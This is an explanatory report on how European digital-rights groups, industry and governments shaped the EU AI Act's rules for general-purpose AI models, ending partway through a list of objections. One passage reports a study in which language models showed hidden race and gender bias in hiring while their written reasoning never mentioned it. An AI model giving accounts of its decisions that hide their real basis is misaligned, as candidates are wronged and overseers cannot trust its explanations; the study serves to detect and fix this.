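# European digital-rights groups and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

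## What are general-purpose AI models, and which groups tried to shape the EU's rules for them?

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit applicants, but one chapter places duties directly on the companies that build general-purpose AI models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, did not include this chapter. The European Parliament and the member-state governments added it during the negotiations, while AI companies and several kinds of non-profit lobbied them heavily. The non-profits included Europe's digital-rights groups, which defend rights such as privacy and non-discrimination in the use of technology.

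### From the developer to the workplace

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model, roughly, as one that can competently do many different tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer is still using for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a standard example. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, note that OpenAI trained it for no specific purpose, and that people use models of this kind to answer emails, draft contracts and run customer-service chats. GPT-4 could also play chess, though badly, most likely because its training data happened to contain descriptions of games. During the 2023 negotiations, the usual term for much the same thing was "foundation model", which the final law dropped.

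The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model becomes a system once somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface, the example given in Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles. ChatGPT, with its text box and saved conversations, is therefore a general-purpose AI system, and the GPT model that produces its answers is a general-purpose AI model. A company that makes both, as OpenAI does, must meet the duties for both. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The European Commission counts them as systems in its guidance and says they typically contain at least one general-purpose model.

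Suppose a company in California trains a language model and sells access to it online. The AI Act calls that company the model's provider. A software firm in Lyon uses the model in a tool that reads CVs and ranks candidates, and sells the tool under its own brand. The Lyon firm is a downstream provider because it builds its product on someone else's model. An employer in Antwerp who buys a licence and uses the tool to draw up shortlists is a deployer. The job applicant has bought nothing and may never learn which model processed their CV. Digital-rights groups mostly speak for people in the applicant's position.

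One organisation can hold two of these roles. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that scores welfare claimants for risk. A company that sells such a system to several municipalities is the provider, and each municipality is a deployer. If Amsterdam commissions a system only for itself and runs it under the city's name, the city has to meet the duties of both provider and deployer.

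The length of the chain makes it hard to decide who should be responsible for a defect. If the CV tool marks down women, the cause may lie in the text on which the Californian company trained its model. The Lyon firm probably cannot inspect that text, and the employer sees only a ranking. Rules for the employer alone would not address that cause. But the Lyon firm and the employer can also introduce defects, such as a badly chosen list of desirable qualities in a candidate, which rules for the developer alone would miss.

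### Why the 2021 proposal did not fit

The Commission's proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, set strict requirements for a list of high-risk uses, required some transparency about others and left the rest alone. A system's place in this scheme depended largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider had in mind and stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. In its recommendations on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2022), an organisation concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from advanced technology, gave an image-recognition system that identifies signs of skin cancer as a clear example of a system with an intended purpose.

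The idea came from product-safety law. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that engineers use for drainage and reinforcement. A manufacturer follows one European standard if the fabric is for a road and another if it is for a dam, and it knows in advance which it is making. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know in advance what the model will be used for. The proposal required a high-risk system's training data to suit the people it would be used on and its accuracy to suit the task, which no developer could ensure for uses it did not know about.

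Moving the duties to whoever used the model for a high-risk purpose was hardly better. A school or a town hall would have needed access to the training data, enough technical knowledge to document the model, and in most cases the means to train it further for the task. Boine and Rolnick doubted that local public bodies could manage this. They expected that some would ignore the rules and that others might avoid using general-purpose models for high-risk work altogether.

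*Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, likewise describes the draft as "a poor fit for foundation models" and adds that it did not anticipate ChatGPT. That is true, but it only partly explains the poor fit. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. The Council of the EU, where member-state governments negotiate, took up the problem a year before ChatGPT appeared.

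The Council changed its position on general-purpose systems twice. Its draft of November 2021 exempted them as such and treated anyone who used one for a high-risk purpose as the provider. In May 2022 it proposed instead that developers whose systems might serve high-risk uses meet most of the high-risk requirements, unless they ruled out such uses in their instructions. Boine and Rolnick observe that a developer could have avoided these requirements simply by writing that exclusion into its terms of use. In the version of November 2022, the Council postponed the details. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the Council agreed on that version.

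### From proposal to enforcement

Parliament and Council agreed on rules for models about a year after ChatGPT's release. Putting the rules into effect took until the summer of 2026.

- April 2021: On 21 April the Commission publishes its proposal, with no rules specific to general-purpose models.
- December 2022: The Council of the EU, in *Council of EU* (2022), announces its formal position on 6 December. Certain high-risk requirements would extend to general-purpose systems, but only after a consultation, an impact assessment and a further legal act to specify how.
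- June 2023: On 14 June Parliament adopts its position, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions in the count given in SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Its text puts duties directly on providers of foundation models, among them to reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, to examine training data for bias and to register each model in an EU database.
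- December 2023: On 8 December the negotiators reach a deal, after what Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call a 36-hour marathon. The European Parliament, in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, announces basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", the law's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models.
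- August 2024: The law enters into force on 1 August.
- August 2025: The duties of model providers begin to apply on 2 August. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to meet them, had come out in July.
- August 2026: On 2 August the Commission gains the power to enforce those duties through its AI Office, the department that supervises general-purpose models. The powers listed in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note, include demanding documents, obtaining access to models, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

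A 2026 package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as their starting date. In the CV example, the Californian developer already has duties and a supervisor who can fine it, but the high-risk requirements will not apply to the Lyon firm or the Antwerp employer for another year.

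Complaint routes also differ along the chain. The European Commission, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), describes a dedicated channel for a downstream provider, such as the Lyon firm, to report the provider of the model it builds on. Members of the public have a separate complaint tool, but it covers the providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises, which are systems whose maker also built the underlying model and systems inside very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities oversee most other systems, so the job applicant would have to complain to one of them.

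### How a trilogue works

Negotiators reached the December 2023 deal in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues and require only that Parliament and Council adopt an identical text. Since the 1990s, the institutions have usually negotiated that text informally first. Del Monte (2025) counts 973 trilogue meetings between 2019 and 2024 in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service.

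Parliament and the Council each negotiate from a mandate. The rapporteur, the member of Parliament responsible for the law, leads Parliament's team, which also includes members from the other political groups. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache. The government that holds the Council's rotating presidency, Spain's in late 2023, negotiates for the member states. The Commission is supposed to help the two sides agree, although Del Monte cites one expert who finds that it often defends its own draft instead.

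The negotiators work from a four-column document. Three columns hold the positions of the three institutions, and the fourth holds the compromise text, which the negotiators fill in as they agree. Staff deal with the more technical points in separate meetings, and the politicians negotiate the contested ones. The result is provisional until Parliament and Council formally approve it. The two institutions seldom change much at that stage, because any amendment would reopen the negotiation.

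This puts outsiders at a disadvantage, and digital-rights groups had complained about it long before the AI Act. EDRi's *Trilogues* (2016), by the largest network of such groups, objected that the negotiators met behind closed doors and generally released no documents, which let lobbyists with contacts in the room learn what the public could not. Part of that criticism is out of date, because Parliament now publishes its mandates and the names of its main negotiators. But in October 2023, during the AI Act trilogue, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how they handle legislative documents, and later concluded that the Council and the Commission still withheld more than the case law allows. Campaign groups that autumn could write open letters and telephone the negotiators, but they could not count on seeing the text under discussion.

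### The groups

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network with an office in Brussels. According to EDRi's *Our Network*, it is made up of more than 50 non-governmental organisations, as well as individual experts, academics and advocates. Full members vote on the network's affairs, affiliates are in the process of becoming members, and observers join discussions without a vote. EDRi had worked on subjects such as surveillance and data protection for two decades before it took up AI, and it coordinated a coalition of organisations on the AI Act.

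Several organisations that took up the same cause are not on EDRi's list. One is AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit with offices in Berlin and Zurich that campaigns on how algorithms affect human rights and democracy.

| Organisation | What it is | Place in EDRi's network |
|---|---|---|
| Access Now | International digital-rights organisation that began in the United States | Member |
| ARTICLE 19 | Free-expression organisation in London; its name refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Member |
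| ECNL (European Center for Not-for-Profit Law) | Legal organisation in The Hague that works on the freedoms civil society depends on | Member |
| Open Future | European think tank on open access to knowledge, data and software | Member |
| Amnesty International | Worldwide human-rights movement | Observer |
| AlgorithmWatch | Non-profit on algorithms, AI and human rights | Outside |
| CDT Europe | Brussels sister organisation of the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington | Outside |
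| Liberties (Civil Liberties Union for Europe) | Network of national civil-liberties organisations, with its main office in Berlin | Outside |
| Corporate Europe Observatory | Brussels watchdog on corporate lobbying of the EU | Outside |
| LobbyControl | German lobbying watchdog in Cologne | Outside |
| Mozilla | American non-profit foundation and its companies, makers of the Firefox browser | Outside |
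| Avaaz | Global online campaigning organisation | Outside |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Research institute in London on data and AI | Outside |

These organisations do not form a single bloc. Some are not European, and several are not digital-rights groups in any strict sense. Amnesty's work goes far beyond technology, and the two lobbying watchdogs focus mainly on who gets access to officials, whatever the law in question. Mozilla makes software and supports open-source AI, so it has a stake in how the rules treat models that anyone can download. EDRi's own members include two American organisations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The groups signed joint letters in changing combinations, and each letter commits only its signatories.

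Frontier-safety advocates, whose main concern is catastrophic harm from the most capable models, also lobby as non-profits. The main ones active in Brussels are the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, SaferAI and Pour Demain. Some on the digital-rights side were unhappy to be grouped with them as civil society. Iwańska and colleagues, who wrote their 2024 guide at ECNL, complained that organisations in the EU debate with "longtermist" views, which give great weight to the far future, drew attention to existential dangers at the expense of harms that AI was already causing. They urged EU and national officials to consult as widely as possible, especially with groups that work on fundamental rights.

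## What did the groups want from the rules before the dispute of November 2023?

From autumn 2022 to autumn 2023, the groups wanted the AI Act to put duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models as well as on the firms and public bodies that use them. They disagreed about how far those duties should go, and above all about whether a volunteer project that gives its model away should have the same duties as OpenAI.

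On 25 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT was released, EDRi, Access Now, ECNL and seven other organisations wrote to members of the European Parliament. Their letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), asked that providers of general-purpose systems meet all the requirements for high-risk systems in the draft AI Act: risk and quality management, data governance, technical documentation, and tests of accuracy and robustness. Firms using the systems would remain responsible for tasks that depend on the particular use, such as human oversight and logging. The provider's duties would apply however it released the system, and the letter's examples included BLOOM and Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society also signed, so digital-rights groups and frontier-safety advocates were asking for the same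 thing at this point.

### The five recommendations of April 2023

By the following spring the Council had a position and Parliament was still writing its own. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, told both what to put in the law. The effort came mainly from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, and the Mozilla Foundation. More than 50 experts and organisations added their names. AlgorithmWatch signed as an organisation, and Daniel Leufer of Access Now signed for himself. The recommendations were:

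1. Define general-purpose AI broadly. The law should cover image recognition, translation and even dull statistical models that a welfare office could adapt to allocate benefits, as well as chatbots. The authors thought the Council's definition a good model.
2. Recognise that the models carry risks of their own. Whatever product they end up in, they can produce hate speech or reproduce phone numbers and medical documents from their training data.
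3. Regulate development as well as use. Developers choose the data and the design and should answer for those choices.
4. Do not let developers escape through a disclaimer. The Council's exemption for developers that ruled out high-risk uses failed only where a developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse. The authors compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which rarely inform anyone.
5. Avoid narrow tests that developers can treat as a checkbox exercise. A face-recognition model may score well overall and much worse on racial minorities, and for newer models hardly any agreed tests existed. Researchers and civil society should have a say in the methods.

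The fifth recommendation is sound as a warning, but it gives a supervisor little to enforce because it calls for rigorous scrutiny before release without naming a test that a developer would have to pass.

AlgorithmWatch published the five points with its own, longer list of harms. It wrote that general-purpose models can discriminate against people and breach their privacy, that companies such as OpenAI exploit workers in the global south to train them, and that the models' energy use worsens the climate crisis. It also wrote that the models favour monopoly because very few companies can afford to build them. It added that they can damage public debate by producing fake images and fake news quickly and cheaply, and by leading people to believe they are dealing with a mind that has intentions.

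None of the five recommendations AlgorithmWatch endorsed deals with energy, working conditions or market power, which were also part of its complaint. It asked the German government, which had a vote in the Council, and the European Parliament to get the five points into the law during the trilogue. It added that businesses and public authorities that build a general-purpose system into their services remain responsible for it, alongside the developer. In the same text, it declined to support the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in AI development.

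### Faults that a downstream firm cannot repair

The case for duties on developers starts with how companies make and sell models. A company trains a model on a very large body of text or images, and the model absorbs prejudices in the data. The company then sells access to the model. One model can be the basis for several hundred applications, according to an estimate in the October 2022 letter, and a fault in the model carries over into each of them.

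Even if a downstream firm could inspect the training data, it would seldom have the staff to analyse them, and it would still not know why the developer made its design choices. The firm can give the model instructions or train it further on its own examples, but it cannot change what went into the original model. A law that regulates only how the model is used therefore puts the duty on a firm that cannot fulfil it. Gebru and colleagues added that the developer earns money from distant applications without answering for them, and so has little reason to spend money on finding faults.

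In the CV example, suppose the Californian company's model has learned from its training text to associate engineering with men, and ranks women lower for engineering jobs. The Lyon firm can remove names from the CVs, but a women's football club or a year of maternity leave may still reveal the candidate's sex. The firm can also instruct the model to ignore sex, or send the same CV twice, once as Marie and once as Marc, and compare the scores. If they differ, it can complain to the Californian company or change supplier.

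AI companies argued that the risk comes from how a system is used. In a September 2022 white paper for EU officials, OpenAI wrote that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". It also used recruitment as an example. OpenAI would not support a customer who used GPT-3 to determine who was eligible for a job, but it might support one who used it to draft job advertisements that a person then checked. Because it sold GPT-3 through an online interface, it could review its customers and stop repeated abuse. TIME made the paper public in June 2023 with Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). According to the part of that article quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), Google and Microsoft had similarly lobbied for the strictest requirements to fall on companies that set out to apply AI to a high-risk use.

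OpenAI expected to qualify for the Council's exemption because it already excluded high-risk uses. But it objected to the exemption's condition, under which a developer that looked for misuse and found some would have "sufficient reasons" to expect more and would lose the exemption, while one that never looked would keep it. OpenAI proposed to exempt developers that excluded high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

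This view has considerable merit. The same model can be used to write a poem or reject a job applicant, and only the employer knows what the job requires and whether anyone reviews the ranking. OpenAI was also right that the Council's condition rewarded ignorance. But its own proposal covered customers' behaviour and would have set no requirements for training data. A company that screens its customers can refuse the Lyon firm, but the model remains biased for any customer the screening misses. A developer that has released a model for download cannot screen anyone.

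*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) allows a more direct test of both views. It had language models decide which candidates to interview, using real CVs from the information-technology sector and changing only the signs of race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. This worked in a bare test, where the models treated the groups almost equally. But when the prompts included details a real employer might add, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent. The differences consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. This is the opposite of the prejudice in the Lyon example, but the candidates rejected because of it have the same complaint.

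Hiding names would not have solved the problem, because the models also inferred race from membership of a college's alumni group. The models' stated reasons did not reveal the problem either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the signs of race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Changing the model's internal computation did work. A model computes long lists of numbers as it reads a CV. Karvonen and Marks found the direction in those numbers that separates Black from white candidates, and the one that separates men from women. They then shifted the numbers along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The differences fell below 2.5 percent in every case and usually below 1 percent. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge.

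This supports the groups on repair, at least for closed models. The researchers made their edit on four open models, and a firm that only buys access through an interface cannot change the necessary numbers inside the model. Gebru and colleagues went further and wrote that such harms "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself", meaning at the developer's stage. But a Lyon firm with an open model and a capable engineer could make this edit without the developer's help.

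The experiment also partly supports the companies' argument. The bias appeared only when the prompt included details about the employer, so a developer running the usual simple test would have found no bias and could honestly have said so. A company would have needed to know how the model was being used to find the bias, and to have access to the model to remove it. The experiment left out detailed job descriptions, compared only two racial groups and used models that newer ones have since replaced, but it still weakens the case for any law that makes one company in the chain responsible for everything.

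*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that firms building on general-purpose models still rely on the developers' assurances about how the models behave. Under the final Act, the first provider of a system can also still use a disclaimer to avoid some duties, which lapse if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

### What AlgorithmWatch added in September

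By September 2023 AlgorithmWatch had drawn up its own, more detailed programme with a University of Amsterdam research group, after a workshop of academics and campaigners. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023) starts from the principle that providers and deployers share responsibility. Its main instrument is the fundamental rights impact assessment, a check of how a system may affect people's rights. Parliament's text required this assessment only from deployers of high-risk systems, but AlgorithmWatch wanted it from both providers and deployers of general-purpose models. The provider would examine the foreseeable effects of the model's training and design, and the deployer those of the particular use. Providers, and at least the deployers of high-risk systems, would have to publish the results.

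Deployers would also have to pass on information that others needed to comply, and providers would have to set up an easy way to report incidents. Regulators would examine the contracts between them, since a large developer can dictate terms to a small customer. AlgorithmWatch wanted the Council's disclaimer clause deleted.

The most useful part for the job applicant is probably the list of rights: to an explanation, to speak to a human, to object to the use of such a system, and to a remedy. The applicant could exercise them against any company in the chain, without having to find out whether the fault began in California, Lyon or Antwerp. If harm was plausible, the company would have to prove that it had done what it reasonably could to prevent the harm. The April brief had barely mentioned any of this.

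The September programme also addressed some of the harms on AlgorithmWatch's list that the five recommendations had not covered. It included environmental impact assessments, protection for the workers who train the models, and a possible extension of EU competition rules to model providers. In April, AlgorithmWatch had endorsed the Council's definition, which covered systems "intended by the provider" to perform general functions. In September it reversed its position on that clause and wanted references to intention removed, so that a regulator could apply the definition without knowing what the provider intended.

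### One demand in eighteen

AlgorithmWatch gave general-purpose AI more attention than the wider coalition did. On 12 July 2023, as the trilogue was getting under way, 150 organisations published a joint statement (Human Rights Watch, *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights*, 2023). EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and nine others had drafted it. The full text, in Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, lists 18 demands, the last of which is about general-purpose AI.

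Eight of the statement's 18 demands concern accountability and redress, such as a right to complain to a national authority. Another eight concern surveillance by police, security services and migration authorities, including a full ban on identifying people by their faces or other bodily features in public places. The remaining two are listed under lobbying by large technology companies. One was to reject a change that would let developers decide for themselves whether their systems counted as high-risk. The other was for "a clear set of obligations" on providers of general-purpose systems, so that smaller firms and users would not bear most of the burden. It did not specify the obligations, and the impact assessments in the statement applied only to users of high-risk systems. EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights*, the network's own summary, does not mention general-purpose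 AI.

The demand on foundation models came last in the statement's list, but the list was unranked, so its position proves little by itself. Parliament had adopted duties for these models a month earlier, so the coalition had those to defend, while it was still fighting for several of its bans and for new rights to redress. Many of the signatories also work with migrants, people with disabilities or ethnic minorities, and had more immediate reasons to worry about policing and border control than about training data. But negotiators who read the statement could not tell which duties the coalition wanted for developers.

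### How much to ask of open-source developers

Mozilla's demands were more specific. In August 2023 its policy researcher Maximilian Gahntz, a main author of the April brief, wrote to Parliament's negotiators. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023) lists three demands from that brief as non-negotiable: the original developers should have duties, with due diligence all along the chain; a disclaimer should not release anyone from those duties; and the definition should be broad.

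Gahntz also found weaknesses in Parliament's text, which he otherwise supported. It defined foundation models by the breadth of their training data and neglected the models' size and computing power. It relied on benchmarks, which go out of date quickly, miss many risks and often come from the developers themselves. It required developers to involve independent experts in testing but did not define independence, so a token consultation could be enough.

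He also asked for "proportionate obligations" on open-source developers. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) noted that the April brief did not consider open source separately. The Mozilla Foundation had raised the matter earlier in *How the EU Can Take on General Purpose AI*, which warned that some proposals would discourage developers from releasing models openly. The foundation wanted relief for small and community-run projects and said it was not asking for an exemption for its own commercial activities.

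*Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* contains the detailed proposal. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published it in July 2023 with Open Future, Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face and LAION. The signatories had different interests. LAION is a non-profit that releases training data, but Hugging Face is a company and GitHub belongs to Microsoft.

The groups identified requirements in Parliament's article on foundation models that a volunteer project could not meet. The biggest obstacle was a quality-management system, which needs staff who know both the law and the technology. Volunteers would also have to pay outside auditors. They often train models on borrowed computers, so they cannot measure the energy they use. The article required providers to keep their documentation for ten years, which is hard for a project without a legal entity, and EleutherAI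 had existed for almost three years before it became one.

EleutherAI and its partners proposed two levels of duties. Basic duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment would apply to every foundation model on the market or in service. Heavier duties, such as quality management, would apply only to models that companies deploy commercially or that exceed a threshold, which the AI Office would set and review.

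The signatories objected to the outside experts, but then listed among the basic duties the whole paragraph of Parliament's text that covers both the experts and the risk assessment. They also wanted the law to say that posting open-source components in a public repository does not count as placing them on the market. A model that its makers only put online for others to download might then be exempt from even the basic duties.

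They departed from the letter of October 2022, whose signatories wanted every high-risk requirement to apply to every provider. That demand rested on the claim that there were only a handful of providers, all "very well-resourced". The claim was doubtful even then, since BLOOM, one of the letter's own examples, came from a year-long collaboration of more than 1,200 researchers using a French public supercomputer. By July 2023 several hundred openly available models met Parliament's definition of a foundation model, according to EleutherAI and its partners. Applying every requirement to all of them would probably have driven out some small projects and left the market to the companies the groups most wanted to restrain.

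The argument for full duties still applies, though, because a biased model harms the job applicant just as much when the Lyon firm got it free. The open-source side replied that openness helps expose such faults. Its example was Lensa, an app that turned photographs into flattering portraits and produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, whose training data LAION had released, so a reporter could search the data and find particular images that encouraged this. The example answers the objection that nobody downstream can see the data, but not the objection about repair, since finding the images does not retrain the model.

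It also depends on what "open" means, because many developers release a model for download but keep the training data secret. In a September paper, AlgorithmWatch proposed that any special treatment should require a licence that meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, the usual standard for such licences, and covers the training data as well as the model. Two of Open Future's directors commented on that paper, so the two camps were at least in contact. Open Future reported in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) that by mid-November a compromise text from the Spanish presidency included key elements of the two-level proposal.

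## How did the groups answer the French, German and Italian call for self-regulation?

In November 2023, weeks before the negotiators were due to finish, the governments of France, Germany and Italy called for codes of conduct instead of binding duties for developers of foundation models. The digital-rights groups that responded all opposed this, but they were less united on what the law should say. Open Future wanted to keep the Spanish presidency's compromise, AlgorithmWatch had five objections to it, and several other groups barely specified what developers should have to do.

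### The Spanish tiers and the breakdown

At the trilogue of 24 October the negotiators seemed close to agreement. Parliament gave up its plan to put the same rules on every foundation model, according to Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, and accepted stricter duties for the most powerful models only. Spain had circulated a plan with three tiers, which an association of AI companies summarised the same day in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023):

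1. All foundation models. Developers would document the model and its training, evaluate it on benchmarks and record the results of their own red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
2. "Very capable" foundation models, which Spain proposed to identify by the computing power that went into training them. Vetted outside testers would examine these models as well.
3. General-purpose AI systems in very wide use. The threshold would be a number of registered business or private users.

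A draft legal text followed on 5 November. It would require all providers to describe what their models could and could not do and to show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. Two days later Spain added a plan for enforcement. According to the law firm Akin Gump's note *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission alone would investigate breaches of some of these duties, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could demand access to a model.

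The Council and Parliament still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the law itself. Spain also proposed removing the exemptions for open-source models, as Thomas Mangin reported for the news service Agence Europe in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

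Then the larger member states objected to the whole approach. Kohn and van Neerven date the breakdown to 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group, which Parliament's representatives left two hours early. The researcher Jascha Bareis gives 10 November in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). The later date is probably right, because Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, recalled in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that Parliament's team had walked out on a Friday, and 10 November was a Friday. He said that on that day he would have put the law's chance of passing at 10 percent at most.

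### What "mandatory self-regulation" meant

*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a joint paper by the governments of Italy, France and Germany, began to circulate on 18 November 2023. The three governments supported the AI Act as a whole and wanted binding rules for general-purpose AI systems and for particular applications, but they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models.

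The mandatory part was a model card, a data sheet that every developer would have to write and make available. It would explain how the model worked, its capabilities and its limits. The governments' examples of what to include were the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. Best practice among developers would determine the rest. The codes of conduct could follow principles from the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of talks on advanced AI among leading industrial countries. They could also follow the approach of Article 69 of the draft law, which encouraged voluntary codes for AI that was not high-risk.

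The three governments proposed light oversight. A governance body "could" help to write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. The EU would impose no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, the EU could set up a system of sanctions, but only after analysing the failures and assessing the impact. The governments did not say how long the observation period would last. They also opposed dividing foundation models into tiers.

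David Meyer explained in the *Fortune* article *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023) that under this plan, the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it. In the recruitment example, the Californian developer would publish a card, and the Lyon firm would have to meet the high-risk duties for its CV tool. If the card was missing or misleading, the Lyon firm could report the developer. The governments did not mention a way for the job applicant to do so.

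### Why the governments and industry wanted it

The governments' main argument of principle was that AI's risks come from how people use it, not from the underlying technology. The Commission's original proposal rested on the same idea, so the governments could present their position as a return to it. They also did not want to write "un-tested norms" into law for a fast-changing technology. European technical standards, which are easier to revise than legislation, could follow later. The German government had made a milder version of the point in an earlier answer to the Bundestag, the German parliament, saying it wanted duties for general-purpose AI to be foreseeable, proportionate and achievable.

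The other reason was competition. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that the law should cover only the uses of AI if Europe wanted a place "in the top AI league worldwide" (*Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, 2023). Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economics ministry, spoke of balancing opportunities against risks in a legal and technical area that was not yet defined.

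France and Germany each had a domestic AI company's interests to consider. Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models backed by SAP and Bosch, among others, had just announced $500 million in funding. Cédric O, Emmanuel Macron's minister for the digital economy until 2022, was a co-founder of the French start-up Mistral and led its lobbying. According to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, O warned that the AI Act could kill Mistral because European start-ups lacked the staff and money for the paperwork required by rules on model development.

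This argument was weaker against Spain's tiered proposal than against Parliament's original text. The strictest duties would have fallen mainly on the leading providers, most of them American, while a smaller European developer would have had to document its model and respect copyright. But Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted to catch up with the leaders, and nobody had yet settled the threshold for the strictest duties, so a company that succeeded might have faced them just as it began to compete.

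Aleph Alpha had accepted considerably stricter rules than the German government proposed less than four weeks later, when it opposed any sanctions at the outset. On 24 October, the company joined the European AI Forum and two other companies, Lengoo and Nyonic, in proposing documentation and internal red-teaming for every foundation model. Developers that published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Developers that kept these closed would need outside red-teaming and a system for reducing risk before release, and independent auditors would check them regularly afterwards. The signatories objected to the cost of extra requirements and to a threshold based on computing power, which they thought unrelated to risk and easy to circumvent. Their exception for open developers also allowed companies to withhold trade secrets.

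Several industry bodies sided with the governments. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported the joint paper in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a press release of 23 November. Bitkom wrote that a model's size does not show how risky it is, and that a developer cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of every application others build with it. It feared that Europe would drive AI companies and specialists abroad. The main business federations of France and Germany, MEDEF and BDI, wanted only basic transparency duties for foundation models and worried that disclosing training data would expose trade secrets.

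DigitalEurope and some thirty national associations also wanted nothing beyond transparency standards. They pointed out in DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023) that only 8 percent of European companies used AI, against a target of 75 percent for 2030, and that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI product on the market under the new law. That figure does little to support their case on foundation models, because it describes the costs of a small firm with a product, such as the one in Lyon, and lighter duties for the model's developer would not reduce those costs.

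On 27 November six technology associations published BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). They wanted "co-regulation", in which companies and other experts would help shape the rules, but did not endorse the French, German and Italian paper by name. They objected to classifying models as "high impact" using criteria with no clear link to risk. They also wanted the law to set up a formal mechanism for developers to tell deployers about a model's capabilities and limits.

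### What the digital-rights groups asked for

AlgorithmWatch's directors, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, responded on 20 November with *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023). They called it reckless to let the whole law fail over this question. They also wrote that some member states wanted to exempt generative AI from any kind of regulation. This was overstated, because the three governments still wanted binding rules for the systems and applications that people use.

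Most of their text, however, criticised the Spanish compromise. They considered it closer to the Council's old position than to Parliament's, and raised five objections:

- Terms such as "well above the average" were too vague to give companies or regulators any certainty.
- The criteria described the model, by its data or computing power, and left out its effects on society and fundamental rights.
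- Size is a poor guide to danger. Careful training on more data can make a large model safer, and a malicious user can do a lot of harm with an average one.
- Providers could escape responsibility through their terms of use as long as they made reasonable efforts to detect abuse.
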